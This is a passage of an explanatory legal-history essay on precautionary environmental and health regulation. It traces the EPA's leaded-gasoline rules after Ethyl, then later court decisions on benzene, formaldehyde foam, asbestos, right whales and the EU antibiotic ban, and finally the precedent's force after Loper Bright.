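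The EPA was right that lead from exhaust was dangerous, but it underestimated how many people were in danger. Its claims about who had blood lead levels above 40 held up better for children than for adults. It had estimated that up to 25 percent of urban children were over that level. Screening programs in the early 1970s found 11 percent, and surveys of 27 other cities found about 17 percent of children under six. The claim about urban adults still looks weak, because with a national average of about 16, few ordinary adults can have been above 40. Wilkey's criticism of that claim was sound, but it matters less now that harm is known to begin far below 40.

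The hypothesis about children and dust has also held up fairly well. The lead in front-yard soil is hard to explain by paint, which would contaminate the back yard too. According to the D.C. Circuit, a city child who ran a finger across a table left undusted for several days and then licked the finger could swallow several times the safe daily amount of lead. But house dust also contains lead from old paint, and how much of a particular child's lead came from paint or gasoline can't be determined from national averages.

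### The *Small Refiner* case

In 1977 Congress gave small refineries a temporary exemption from the EPA's limit of 0.5 grams per gallon. In 1982, as the exemption was about to expire, the EPA asked whether it should relax the limit, either for small refiners or for everyone. Vice President George Bush had put the lead rules on a list of 30 regulations for possible relief. All 60 independent health professionals who commented opposed relaxing the limit, and the EPA tightened it instead. From July 1983 all refiners would have to meet a limit of 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline. This limit was stricter, despite the higher number, because refiners could no longer average in their growing sales of unleaded fuel. The EPA expected the change to reduce lead use in 1990 by 58 percent.

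A group of small refiners sued, and Judge Patricia Wald wrote the opinion upholding the 1.10 limit. The panel included Wilkey, the main dissenter in *Ethyl*, who did not write separately. Wald contrasted the "significant risk" of 1973 with what she now called "compelling evidence" that gasoline was a major cause of lead poisoning in young children. She thought this evidence would have justified banning lead from gasoline entirely.

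The EPA arguably now had the evidence Wilkey had wanted in 1976, but the strongest of it existed only because refiners had started using less lead. If lead use had stayed constant, the survey could not have compared a fall in gasoline lead with changes in people's blood lead. The health rule may not have been indispensable to that fall, since new cars with catalytic converters needed unleaded gasoline anyway. The EPA had also postponed its 0.5 limit until October 1980, after the survey ended. Nobody has a clear way to separate the effect of the health rule from that of the unleaded gasoline rule.

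Even with stronger evidence of harm, the EPA had difficulty defending its limit. The agency argued that it could justify any limit by showing that gasoline lead was harmful and that the rule would reduce it. Wald called this argument "simpleminded" and required the EPA to explain why it had chosen 1.10. She wrote that the agency's explanation on health was "sloppy" because it had not estimated how any other uniform limit would affect the lead in people's blood. She accepted the number because the EPA had also weighed the cost to refiners.

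Wald was stricter about facts the agency could have looked up. The small refiners said they sold mostly to rural areas, where lead did less harm. The EPA replied that they might ship gasoline to cities by pipeline and that this possibility was enough. Wald disagreed. *Ethyl* allowed regulation when evidence was hard to get, but an agency could not act on a guess without first making "a reasonable effort to develop the facts". This settled a question that Wright had not needed to address.

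The EPA won the point anyway, because Wald herself calculated from the refiners' own figures that at least 39 percent of their output went to cities. She said she was only adding detail to a reason the EPA had given, but her calculation comes close to what Wilkey had accused Wright of doing.

### The 1985 rule and the end of leaded gasoline

In March 1985 the EPA cut the limit on lead in leaded gasoline from 1.10 to 0.10 grams per gallon. It did not cut the limit to zero because some older engines needed a little lead to protect their valves. *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by GAO, the investigative office of Congress, put the amount they needed at 0.04 to 0.07 grams per gallon.

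In 1973 the EPA estimated the cost of its rule but not the dollar value of the benefits. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) estimated both for the new rule. The benefits included savings on medical care for children and on car maintenance. The rule would also discourage drivers from putting leaded fuel in cars built for unleaded, which some had been doing and which ruined the catalytic converters.

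The size of the net benefit depends on what is counted. *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*, from the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group, gives $700 million for 1985. The EPA, reviewing 15 of its own impact analyses, credited the one on lead with raising net benefits by $6.7 billion. Much of the difference is probably heart disease avoided by lowering adults' blood pressure. The agency was still asking for comments on the link between lead and blood pressure when it issued the rule.

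Schwartz (1994) later wrote that the analysis "neutralized the cost issue" and left people arguing mainly about timing, even though eliminating lead would cost more than $500 million a year. He was judging his own work, but the contrast he drew with the federal housing department is fair. The department had made little progress in removing lead paint from homes, which would cost billions, and it had no comparable estimate of the benefits.

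Congress banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles from 1 January 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in July 2021, almost a century after the first sales in the United States. Small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### What replaced lead

Refiners made up for the lost octane partly by processing gasoline further and partly with other additives. The most troublesome additive was methyl tert-butyl ether, or MTBE. It dissolves in water more readily than the rest of gasoline, so it spreads farther underground when a storage tank leaks. In 1995 Santa Monica, California, discovered high levels of MTBE in its wells. By 2007 half the states had banned or restricted it. Estimates of the national clean-up cost range from $1 billion to $30 billion.

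The Clean Air Act's safeguard against bad substitutes did not apply to the removal of lead. The EPA had to publish a finding about substitutes only before prohibiting an additive altogether, as the D.C. Circuit noted in 1983. The agency's rules only limited lead, and Congress imposed the final ban. A finding might not have helped anyway, because the EPA would have had to consider only whether the substitute's emissions would be as dangerous, and MTBE caused damage by leaking.

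Lead regulation is only partly to blame for MTBE. Congress separately required some gasoline to contain added oxygen, which MTBE supplies, and refiners moved to ethanol after Congress dropped that requirement in 2005. MTBE mainly makes water taste bad at very low concentrations, which is a much smaller harm than lowering the intelligence of a generation of children, but any account of how the lead rules turned out should include it. Angrand and colleagues warn that manganese, which is known to damage the nervous system, would be a worse substitute if refiners turned to it.

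### Whether one success vindicates precaution

The claim that Wright was right about lead needs a qualification, because he ruled only on the 1973 record, and later blood tests cannot improve that record. Even if he was right about lead, it would not follow that precaution works.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulators restrict ten substances on evidence about as good as the EPA's, and only two are harmful. Restricting those two produces measurable improvements, and people write about them. For the other eight, exposure falls and nobody gets ill, which is also what people would see if the rules had prevented an illness. If eight of the ten had been harmful, there would still be a famous success. So one known success is almost no evidence of whether the regulators were right two times in ten or eight.

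*Reserve Mining*, which Wright relied on, is a useful comparison because its prediction has not come true so far as anyone can tell. Researchers who compared cancer rates in Duluth with those in Minneapolis and St Paul found no consistent excess of stomach or bowel cancer. The early studies ended too soon to rule out cancers that take decades to appear, and the city began filtering its water in the 1970s, so nobody can observe what a lifetime of drinking the fibres would have done. But later research on asbestos in other water supplies has not found consistent evidence of harm either. The Eighth Circuit had been stricter about inhaled asbestos, whose link to cancer is far better established.

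This does not show that the Eighth Circuit was wrong to act. It had called the probability of harm low, and most low-probability harms do not occur. In the earlier example, substance B had a 2 percent chance of making 10,000 people ill. An agency that restricted fifty such substances should expect only one of them to be harmful, but the fifty rules might still be worth their cost.

Counting how many predictions proved right is therefore the wrong way to test a precautionary statute. A proper test would consider how probable regulators thought each harm was, how often harms of that probability turned out to be real, and what the unnecessary rules cost. It would also include the cases in which regulators waited. Lead is one of those too, since Americans burned leaded gasoline for half a century before the EPA acted. Angrand and colleagues cite lead as a lesson in the danger of ignoring early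 warnings, but they also chose their example knowing how it had ended.

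## Later courts that demanded more proof

The EPA won *Ethyl* because its statute let it act on danger and the judges largely deferred to the agency's assessment of that danger. Other agencies that acted on predicted harm had different statutes, and some faced stricter judges. The most important defeat came four years later, over benzene, which everyone agreed could cause cancer.

### Benzene and significant risk

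Manufacturers use benzene to make solvents, detergents and pesticides, and gasoline can contain up to 2 percent benzene. By 1977, studies of heavily exposed workers had linked it to leukemia. At the time, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allowed an average of 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm in February 1978, but the U.S. Supreme Court set the new limit aside in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case.

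OSHA's statute looks at least as protective as the Clean Air Act. For toxic materials, it requires the Secretary of Labor to set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that no employee will suffer material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. But another provision defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment." The main question in the case was whether this definition limited the agency's power.

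The evidence was strong for high exposures but thin for 10 ppm. OSHA's research arm had found seven leukemia deaths among 748 workers at two Ohio plants, when 1.4 would have been expected. Its report mistakenly put their exposure at roughly 0 to 15 ppm. The researchers had relied on a 1946 document that described the air as "safe" at a time when 100 ppm was considered safe, and a 1948 survey of one of the plants had measured well over 100 ppm.

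Only one study, by Dow Chemical, suggested a leukemia risk at low levels. It found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 were expected, and none of the three seemed to have breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. But all three had probably worked with other suspected carcinogens, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure. The researchers said the study did not prove a link.

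OSHA did not try to show how dangerous 10 ppm was. Its policy was to assume that a carcinogen has no safe level unless industry proves otherwise, and to set the lowest feasible limit. When it proposed the rule, it asked for comments on whether companies could achieve 1 ppm, but not on whether 10 ppm was harmful. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected this figure and said only that the benefits were "likely" to be "appreciable". It expected companies to spend about $266 million on equipment and around $200 million more in the first year.

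Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality of four justices. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to show, with substantial evidence, that the existing limit "at least more likely than not" left workers facing a significant risk. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the rule because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to choose between lives and money.

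Stevens gave two examples to illustrate "significant." A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but if regularly inhaling gasoline vapors with 2 percent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. The second risk is a million times larger than the first, and Stevens did not say where between them a risk becomes significant. He said that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA should decide in the first instance which risks were significant.

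Under the "more likely than not" standard, OSHA had to show that a significant risk probably existed, not that a worker would probably die. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death could be such a risk. The test is therefore compatible with Wright's rule that a less probable harm can count if it is severe enough.

The industry's own estimate of two deaths every six years would arguably have met the requirement. Over a 45-year career, that comes to 15 deaths among 30,000 workers, or one in 2,000. This risk is half of Stevens's one-in-a-thousand example and 500,000 times his one-in-a-billion example. The witness called the estimate a maximum, but OSHA could have argued that even this many deaths was significant. Stevens listed this among the arguments OSHA might have had in mind, but ruled against the agency because it had never made that finding.

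Stevens also allowed OSHA to act cautiously without anything close to scientific certainty. It could use conservative assumptions about carcinogens if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them, even at the risk of protecting workers too much. He cited McGowan's 1974 opinion on asbestos dust, one of the sources of Wright's approach. He also suggested that if OSHA set a limit of 5 ppm, for example, it could still require medical tests for workers exposed to less, and tighten the limit if the tests showed that its assumptions had been too optimistic.

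Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting for four justices, thought even this requirement could be impossible to meet. Leukemia from benzene can take from two to more than 20 years to appear, and longer at lower exposures. Employers had only recently had to reduce exposure to 10 ppm, so nobody would have direct evidence about levels between 1 and 10 ppm for a long time. Marshall argued that if OSHA had to put a number on the risk, it would either do nothing or "deceive the public" by presenting arbitrary assumptions as an estimate, and workers would bear the risk while the uncertainty lasted.

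Justice Lewis Powell, who joined most of Stevens's opinion, agreed with Marshall that the statute did not require a numerical estimate when no known method could produce a reasonable one. Powell and the four dissenters thus formed a majority against requiring such an estimate in every case. Marshall also noted that OSHA might be able to reissue the same rule if it reviewed the evidence, made cautious assumptions and called the risk significant.

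In 1986 the D.C. Circuit wrote in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC* that it was undisputed that benzene poses significant health risks. In 1987 OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. The Supreme Court's ruling thus did not prevent the rule, but employers could go on exposing workers to up to 10 ppm for about ten years after OSHA first tried to stop them. That first attempt was an emergency limit, which an appeals court blocked in May 1977.

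The U.S. Supreme Court did not overrule *Ethyl*, and the lead rule might have survived the Benzene test because the EPA had made the finding that OSHA omitted and had measured lead in people who breathed ordinary city air. But Stevens changed the burden of proof for workplace rules. Wright had asked whether a rational official could find a significant risk, whereas OSHA had to show that one probably existed.

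OSHA could still meet this burden with imperfect studies. Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson*, a digest of a 1986 D.C. Circuit decision, describes how the agency did so for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilize equipment. The judges held that the studies together supported a finding of significant risk, though individual ones may have been flawed. They also accepted a mathematical model based on an animal study. Wright had treated the lead evidence similarly.

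The test did stop OSHA in other industries. All the medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills had some biological effect similar to that of dust in cotton textile mills. Yet OSHA concluded, according to a Justice Department brief, that it had too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits would reduce. The experts recommended medical checks on the workers, partly to collect evidence for a better estimate.

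### Formaldehyde and the rat study

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the benzene rule before the Supreme Court did. It was stricter still in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), when it overturned a ban on a type of foam insulation.

Builders pumped urea-formaldehyde foam into the walls of houses, where it could release formaldehyde gas. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) began investigating the foam in 1978 and banned it from homes and schools in April 1982. The CPSC's statute allowed it to ban products that posed an "unreasonable risk of injury", but required substantial evidence for that finding. The CPSC had received more than 600 complaints of ill effects. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, the agency also had tests showing that homes with the foam contained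 significantly more formaldehyde than other homes.

The commission's main evidence about cancer was an experiment by the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, a laboratory funded by chemical companies. Rats that breathed high concentrations of formaldehyde developed cancer of the nose. In the early results, mice and rats on lower doses did not. The commission put the rat results into a model to estimate how many people would get cancer from the much lower concentrations in their homes.

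The judges objected that the commission had not chosen the test homes at random and that many belonged to people who had complained, so the measurements did not show what a typical resident breathed. They also thought that a single experiment on about 240 rats was too small to support a precise estimate of human risk. In its petition for a rehearing, CPSC replied that a New York University animal study had closely matched the results and that the judges were wrong to demand precise estimates at all. The petition failed, and Solicitor General Rex Lee, who decides which cases the government takes to the Supreme Court, did not appeal. But CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted* reported that he assured the commission he did not disagree with the merit of the ban.

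The objection about the homes is sound, and resembles Wilkey's complaint that the EPA had drawn conclusions about the public from tunnel and garage workers. The objection about the rats is harder to reconcile with *Ethyl*. The D.C. Circuit had written that judges "need not seek a single dispositive scientific study", and it counted a tracer experiment on two men in the EPA's favour. But it was applying a more lenient test of review, and the EPA had many other studies. The Fifth Circuit could fairly ask more of an agency that relied on one experiment to produce a number. But if the number was too precise for the data, the commission could have given a range, and the ban might still have been reasonable.

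Scientists later took the rat study more seriously than the judges had. According to the National Academies, all the relevant agencies based their risk assessments on its data, although researchers kept arguing about how formaldehyde causes cancer and what the results meant for people. In 2004 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen. Residents breathed far less formaldehyde than the rats did, so the classification doesn't show that the foam caused many cancers. The commission was right that the gas could be dangerous, but nobody has established how much harm the ban would have prevented.

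### Asbestos, where the injury was known

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, even though nobody doubted that asbestos had killed large numbers of workers. The EPA had proposed the ban in January 1986 under the Toxic Substances Control Act and issued it in 1989, phasing out nearly all asbestos products.

The statute let the EPA regulate a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", but only with the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. It also required substantial evidence. The judges held that the EPA had banned asbestos without properly evaluating the options between a ban and doing nothing. They also faulted its treatment of substitutes, some of which might be dangerous too. They thought Congress could not have meant the agency to spend $200 million to $300 million to save about seven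 lives, the EPA's own estimate for some of the products.

*Corrosion Proof Fittings* is a poor example of a court rejecting predicted harm, because the EPA had observed injury and lost for failing to justify its remedy. Section 211 of the Clean Air Act imposed a much lighter duty, since the EPA did not have to compare every alternative before limiting lead. *Corrosion Proof Fittings* shows how much a statute can require of an agency after the danger is proved, and it does not contradict *Ethyl* on what counts as danger.

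The ban survived only for products that manufacturers had already stopped making, and the EPA had to ask the Fifth Circuit (1992) to clarify which ones those were. Rothschild (2024), a legal scholar, writes that after the ruling the EPA did not try again to use its power under the act to prohibit chemicals. She notes that companies have never tested the vast majority of chemicals for safety.

Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In 2022 the EPA proposed to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF 2022) supported the ban but wanted it to take effect after 180 days for the main industrial uses, instead of the more than two years the EPA had proposed. The EPA issued the final rule in March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt.

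### Right whales and worst-case assumptions

The D.C. Circuit, which decided *Ethyl*, issued its most serious challenge to precaution in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023). The case concerned the North Atlantic right whale, whose numbers had fallen from almost 500 in 2011 to 368. Most right whales die from ship strikes or entanglement in fishing gear. The dispute was over how many of these deaths the American lobster fishery caused.

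The Endangered Species Act requires the National Marine Fisheries Service to write a "biological opinion" on how a fishery in federal waters affects a protected species. The Service must use "the best scientific and commercial data available" to decide whether the fishery is "not likely" to jeopardize the species' survival. If the Service finds jeopardy, the fishery must change its methods, close, or get an exemption from a special committee.

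The data were poor. Between 2010 and 2018, investigators traced only two deaths or probably fatal injuries from entanglement to American gear, but they could not trace most entanglements to any country. The Service believed that people find fewer than half of the whales that die. It also believed that entanglement causes an unusually large share of the unseen deaths, because whales that drag gear for a long time may lose buoyancy and sink. The true number of deaths from American gear was therefore very probably higher than two, by an unknown amount.

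The Service filled the gap with assumptions that favoured the whales. It set aside the confirmed entanglements and relied on a study of scars, which it said gave the species "the benefit of the doubt". It estimated that the federal lobster and crab fisheries entangled more than 9 percent of the whales each year and killed about 46 every decade. That would be one in eight of the surviving whales, and about twenty times the rate of confirmed deaths. The Service also used worst-case values in its population projections, and admitted that the results "very likely overestimate" the likelihood of a decline.

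To avoid finding jeopardy, the Service promised to reduce entanglements to nearly zero by 2030. Its first rule required lobstermen to mark their ropes, use weaker ones and put more traps on each line, and restricted fishing in some areas for part of the year. The Service expected the rule to cost lobstermen $50 million to $90 million over six years. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the rule was too weak, and won in the trial court. The lobstermen sued, arguing that it was too strict, then lost and appealed. Congress then declared the rule sufficient until the end of 2028, but the appeals judges held that the lobstermen could still challenge it as too strict.

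Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for a unanimous panel, ruled for the lobstermen. The Service had justified its approach with one sentence in a 1979 congressional report, which said that the statute's wording continued to give the species the benefit of the doubt. Ginsburg replied that the statute's standard is what is "likely", which calls for an empirical judgment, and that an expert who leans towards worst cases to help a "favored side" distorts that judgment. "It is not the province of a scientific consultant to pick whales over people," he wrote, a line that Bloomberg Law's *Right Whale Protections Not Scientifically Based, D.C. Cir. Says* (2023) quoted. The D.C. Circuit vacated the biological opinion for the lobster and crab fisheries and sent the rule back to the Service.

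The decision is compatible with *Ethyl* if one separates two ways of being cautious. In the formula p × H ≥ T, an agency can set a low threshold T and act on a fairly small expected harm. It can also raise its estimate of the probability p. Wright allowed the EPA to act on a risk short of probable harm because the word "endanger" permitted it. Ginsburg objected to raising the estimate. An agency that does both counts its caution twice, and readers of its estimate can't tell how much of it comes from data.

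Worst-case assumptions also compound. Suppose a hypothetical estimate depends on three independent unknown quantities, and for each the agency assumes a value pessimistic enough that the true value has only a 10 percent chance of being as bad or worse. The chance that all three are that bad is one in a thousand. An official who has made three moderately cautious choices may not realize that the result is so extreme.

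But the distinction is less clear when data are missing, because there may be no neutral estimate to start from. The EPA's claim that children swallow lead from exhaust depended on an assumption about where dust comes from, and the companies could have called that assumption pessimistic. Stevens had also allowed OSHA to make conservative assumptions in interpreting data, which is closer to raising p than to lowering T. The difference most likely comes from the statutes, since Congress told OSHA to assure that no employee suffers material harm but told the Fisheries Service to say what is likely.

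Allan argues in *Turning Tides*, a law journal article, that the ruling prevents the Service from using predictive models to judge jeopardy. This seems too strong. Ginsburg rejected assumptions that the Service had chosen because they favoured the whales, and a model that used the most plausible values and reported the range around them would not have that fault. Allan's worry is more convincing in practice, since opponents can describe almost any assumption about unseen deaths as a worst case. The ruling also does not consider that lobstermen lose money if the Service is too strict, while the species may become extinct if it is too lenient. Ginsburg would answer that Congress has to decide how much weight to give that difference.

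In August 2026 the same court still accepted precautionary regulation when it unanimously upheld the EPA's decision to list two persistent industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances under the law on contaminated site clean-up. Jaffe (2026), in *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty*, points out that the judges cited *Ethyl* and that one of them was Neomi Rao, a prominent critic of regulation. Rao had also joined Ginsburg's opinion. The two rulings are consistent because the clean-up law covers substances that "may present substantial danger", whereas the whale case depended on the word "likely".

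### The European Union's test

American courts read each statute to decide whether it allows precaution. The European Union's treaties make precaution a principle of environmental policy, and courts there also apply it to health. The leading decision is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), from the court now called the General Court.

Farmers gave animals small doses of virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to make them grow faster. Regulators feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, which would make related human medicines less effective. In 1998 the EU Council, which represents the member governments, withdrew permission for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed. Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, argued that nobody had proved that resistance passed to humans this way. The EU's scientific committee on animal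 nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health.

The judges upheld the ban. They held that the authorities could act before the reality and seriousness of a risk were fully apparent, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk. The best scientific data available at the time had to adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they were not conclusive. The authorities also had to get a scientific assessment before acting. They could reject its conclusion, provided they gave reasons based on evidence of comparable scientific quality.

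This test is close to Wright's, which also ruled out mere guesses. The EU judges were more explicit in separating the scientific assessment of a risk from the political decision about how much risk is acceptable, and in telling officials what to do when they disagree with their own experts. The EPA would probably have satisfied them on the first point, but on the second it would have had to answer the other departments' criticism in more detail.

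The *Pfizer* test does not put a number on "hypothetical", so the word can be disputed in the same way as "significant". The test also does not require a numerical estimate, so the Council could ban virginiamycin without predicting how many patients would fall ill. The Fifth Circuit might not have accepted that from an American agency. In 2006, the EU extended its ban to all antibiotics used to promote growth.

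### What numerical estimates cost

After the Benzene case, American agencies relied increasingly on quantitative risk assessment. Scientists usually identify a hazard, work out how its effects change with the dose, estimate how much people are exposed to, and combine the results into an estimate of risk. *De-Risking Environmental Law* (Boyd 2024) argues that this method has mainly constrained agencies, because opponents can always dispute a model or ask for another study.

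Boyd notes that the EPA has been reassessing the cancer risk from dioxin for more than thirty years, with estimates that vary by a factor of 1,000. Assessments of formaldehyde and the solvent trichloroethylene have also taken decades. After evidence emerged that the pesticide chlorpyrifos harmed the developing brain, the EPA took more than ten years to act, and did so only after repeated court orders. Boyd quotes a 2009 National Academy of Sciences report that called the process "bogged down". He concludes that environmental law suffers from too much science and not enough law, and that agencies need a principle for deciding under uncertainty because more research will rarely remove it.

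Boyd argues persuasively that the process has failed to produce timely answers, but the claim that the demand for numbers caused the failure is harder to prove. Companies with a lot of money at stake would probably contest any method, and some administrations did not want to regulate. The courts are also only partly responsible. Five justices in the Benzene case rejected a requirement to quantify every risk. Agencies that spent decades refining their estimates therefore did more than the Supreme Court had asked, although *Gulf South* gave them a reason to fear stopping early.

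The history of lead supports both sides. In 1973 the EPA's calculation of how much lead in the air was dangerous was among the weaker parts of its case. If the judges had insisted on a reliable number, the EPA might have lost even though exhaust was dangerous. By 1985 the agency had better data, and its estimates of costs and benefits helped it tighten the limit. Powell's position in the Benzene case fits both episodes, because he wanted an agency to use the best estimation methods it had and to rely on expert judgment when no method could give a reasonable number.

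## The precedent's legal force today

No court has overruled *Ethyl*, and the D.C. Circuit cited it in its August 2026 decision on PFOA and PFOS. But Congress dropped the words "will endanger" in 1977, and the Supreme Court has since changed how judges review federal agencies, so some parts of Wright's opinion now carry more weight than others.

Wright deferred to the EPA's reading of the statute, as judges often did at the time, and to its technical judgment about the studies. He also concluded for himself that the EPA's reading was "correct". In late 2026 a lawyer can no longer rely on Wright's deference to the EPA on what the statute means, but can still cite Wright's own interpretation and his treatment of the evidence.

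### Who decides what a statute means

From 1984, under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court ended this requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers their boats had to carry, and lower courts had upheld the rule by deferring to the agency. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, cited the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". Judges must therefore find the best reading themselves. They can learn from an agency's view, particularly one it adopted soon after Congress passed the law and has kept since, but they do not have to accept it.

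Roberts left earlier decisions in place. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes his statement that earlier holdings "are still subject to statutory stare decisis". Under that principle, courts normally keep to an earlier reading of a statute and leave Congress to correct any mistake. *Ethyl* was decided eight years before *Chevron* and does not depend on it. The Clean Air Act sends challenges to nationwide EPA rules to the D.C. Circuit, where a three-judge panel cannot overrule *Ethyl* because the full court decided it. The Supreme Court is free to disagree with *Ethyl*.

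A lawyer defending Wright's interpretation today would start with the words Congress adopted in 1977, "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger". In a footnote to *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court wrote that Congress had adopted this wording to approve the *Ethyl* decision. The footnote was not essential to the outcome, so it does not bind later courts as a holding would, but it is better support than a lower court's deference to the EPA in 1976.

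Roberts also accepted that the best reading of some statutes is that Congress gave an agency discretion. He mentioned words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable", and cited a water pollution provision that depends on the judgment of the EPA's Administrator. The endangerment sections of the Clean Air Act contain both kinds of language, since the Administrator must act on pollution that "in his judgment" may "reasonably" be anticipated to endanger people. Judges still decide how far that discretion extends, so a court today would decide for itself whether "endanger" covers a small chance of a great harm. If it does, the EPA would decide whether a particular pollutant presents such a chance, and judges would review that decision with deference.

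### Deference on scientific evidence

Roberts noted in *Loper Bright* that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to defer to agencies on facts and policy, but not on law. Less than seven weeks later, a unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld an EPA rule on ethylene oxide in *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). Garcia, who wrote the opinion, did not mention *Loper Bright*. The main issue was whether the EPA had chosen a defensible statistical model of cancer risk.

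The EPA had calculated that for people living near certain chemical plants, the highest lifetime cancer risk from the gas was four times the level it generally considers acceptable. Texas's environmental agency had a model that put the risk about 3,000 times lower. If Texas was right, the risk was roughly 1/750 of the acceptable level, and the EPA had no reason to tighten its limits.

Both models used data on workers who sterilized equipment between 1938 and 1986. Researchers had few exposure measurements from before 1978, so they estimated earlier levels from records of each plant's equipment. The EPA fitted several curves to the data on individual workers and chose one made of two straight lines, steep at low exposures and flatter at high ones. Two statistical measures showed that this curve fitted well overall. The EPA also plotted the curves against averages of the data and looked to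 see which one fitted best at low exposures, because the public breathes much less of the gas than the workers did. The companies called this "simply eyeballing" the data. Texas preferred a single line with a shallow slope.

The companies' best argument was a check by Texas, which had used the EPA's model to predict how many of the workers would die of lymphoid cancers and got a number well above the actual one. The EPA replied that people who hold jobs are healthier than the general population, and that Texas had not allowed enough for this. Texas had assumed a difference of 15 to 16 percent, while the data indicated 22 to 28 percent. The companies did not address this reply in their briefs, and Garcia found it adequate.

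Garcia wrote that in such matters the court gives the EPA an "extreme degree of deference". Quoting an earlier case, he said judges would reject a model only if it "bears no rational relationship" to the data. He did not find the EPA's model better than Texas's, which he allowed might have advantages. This is close to Wright's approach in *Ethyl*, and perhaps more generous to the agency. But the EPA had prepared its case more thoroughly than in 1973. It had spent 18 years on the assessment and submitted it to outside scientists. When Texas finished its own model after the comment period, the EPA reopened the matter to take comments on that model. Garcia stressed that the companies could not name an objection the EPA had failed to answer.

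In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit deferred to the EPA's scientific work even though the agency no longer defended it. In 2024 the EPA had lowered the limit on fine soot in outdoor air from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, but after a change of administration it asked the court to vacate the rule. The EPA argued that the statute required a "thorough review" of all the science before any revision, and that it had not done one (Vargas 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). The judges interpreted the provision themselves and unanimously disagreed. They held that Congress required the full review only every five years, and that the evidence the EPA had gathered for the 2024 rule supported the new limit.

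Other courts do not have to follow *Ethyl*, and the Fifth Circuit still demands more from the EPA. According to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*, a panel there struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on the solvent methylene chloride in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA* (2026). It held that the EPA's method for determining unreasonable risk exceeded the agency's authority and lacked substantial evidence. The EPA had issued the rule under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which has stricter evidence requirements than the Clean Air Act. On 19 November 2026, another Fifth Circuit panel left the 2024 asbestos ban in place, but only because none of the challengers had shown standing to sue.

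### Thin data and unanswered objections

The Supreme Court has been fairly tolerant of predictions based on poor data. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its limits on how many newspapers and broadcasting stations one company could own, predicting that this was unlikely to reduce ownership by women and minorities. The ownership data were incomplete, and an appeals court had told the commission to study the question further. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that agencies often lack perfect data and have no general duty to commission studies. The Court found that the commission had asked for evidence, received little that contradicted its prediction, and drawn a reasonable conclusion. The decision helps a regulator in the EPA's position in 1973, although the commission was predicting an absence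 of harm.

The Court was less forgiving in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The EPA had rejected 23 states' plans for reducing the ozone pollution that their industries send to other states, and imposed a single federal plan. It based the required controls partly on the point at which further spending across those states would stop being cost-effective. Other courts then temporarily blocked the rejections for about half of the states. The remaining states asked the Supreme Court to suspend the federal plan, and five justices agreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that commenters had asked whether the calculations would hold with fewer states, and that the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting for four justices, doubted that anyone had raised this clearly. She also thought the EPA's method did not depend on the number of states.

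*Ohio* was a preliminary ruling, but it shows that a technically detailed rule can fail because of one gap in its explanation. Wilkey's complaint about the missing Seven Cities count would be more dangerous to the agency now than it was in 1976. Answering only the easy comments would not be enough, since the justices in *Ohio* disagreed about whether anyone had raised the issue with the EPA. A careful agency would test whether its conclusion holds when its main assumptions change, even if nobody has asked it to.

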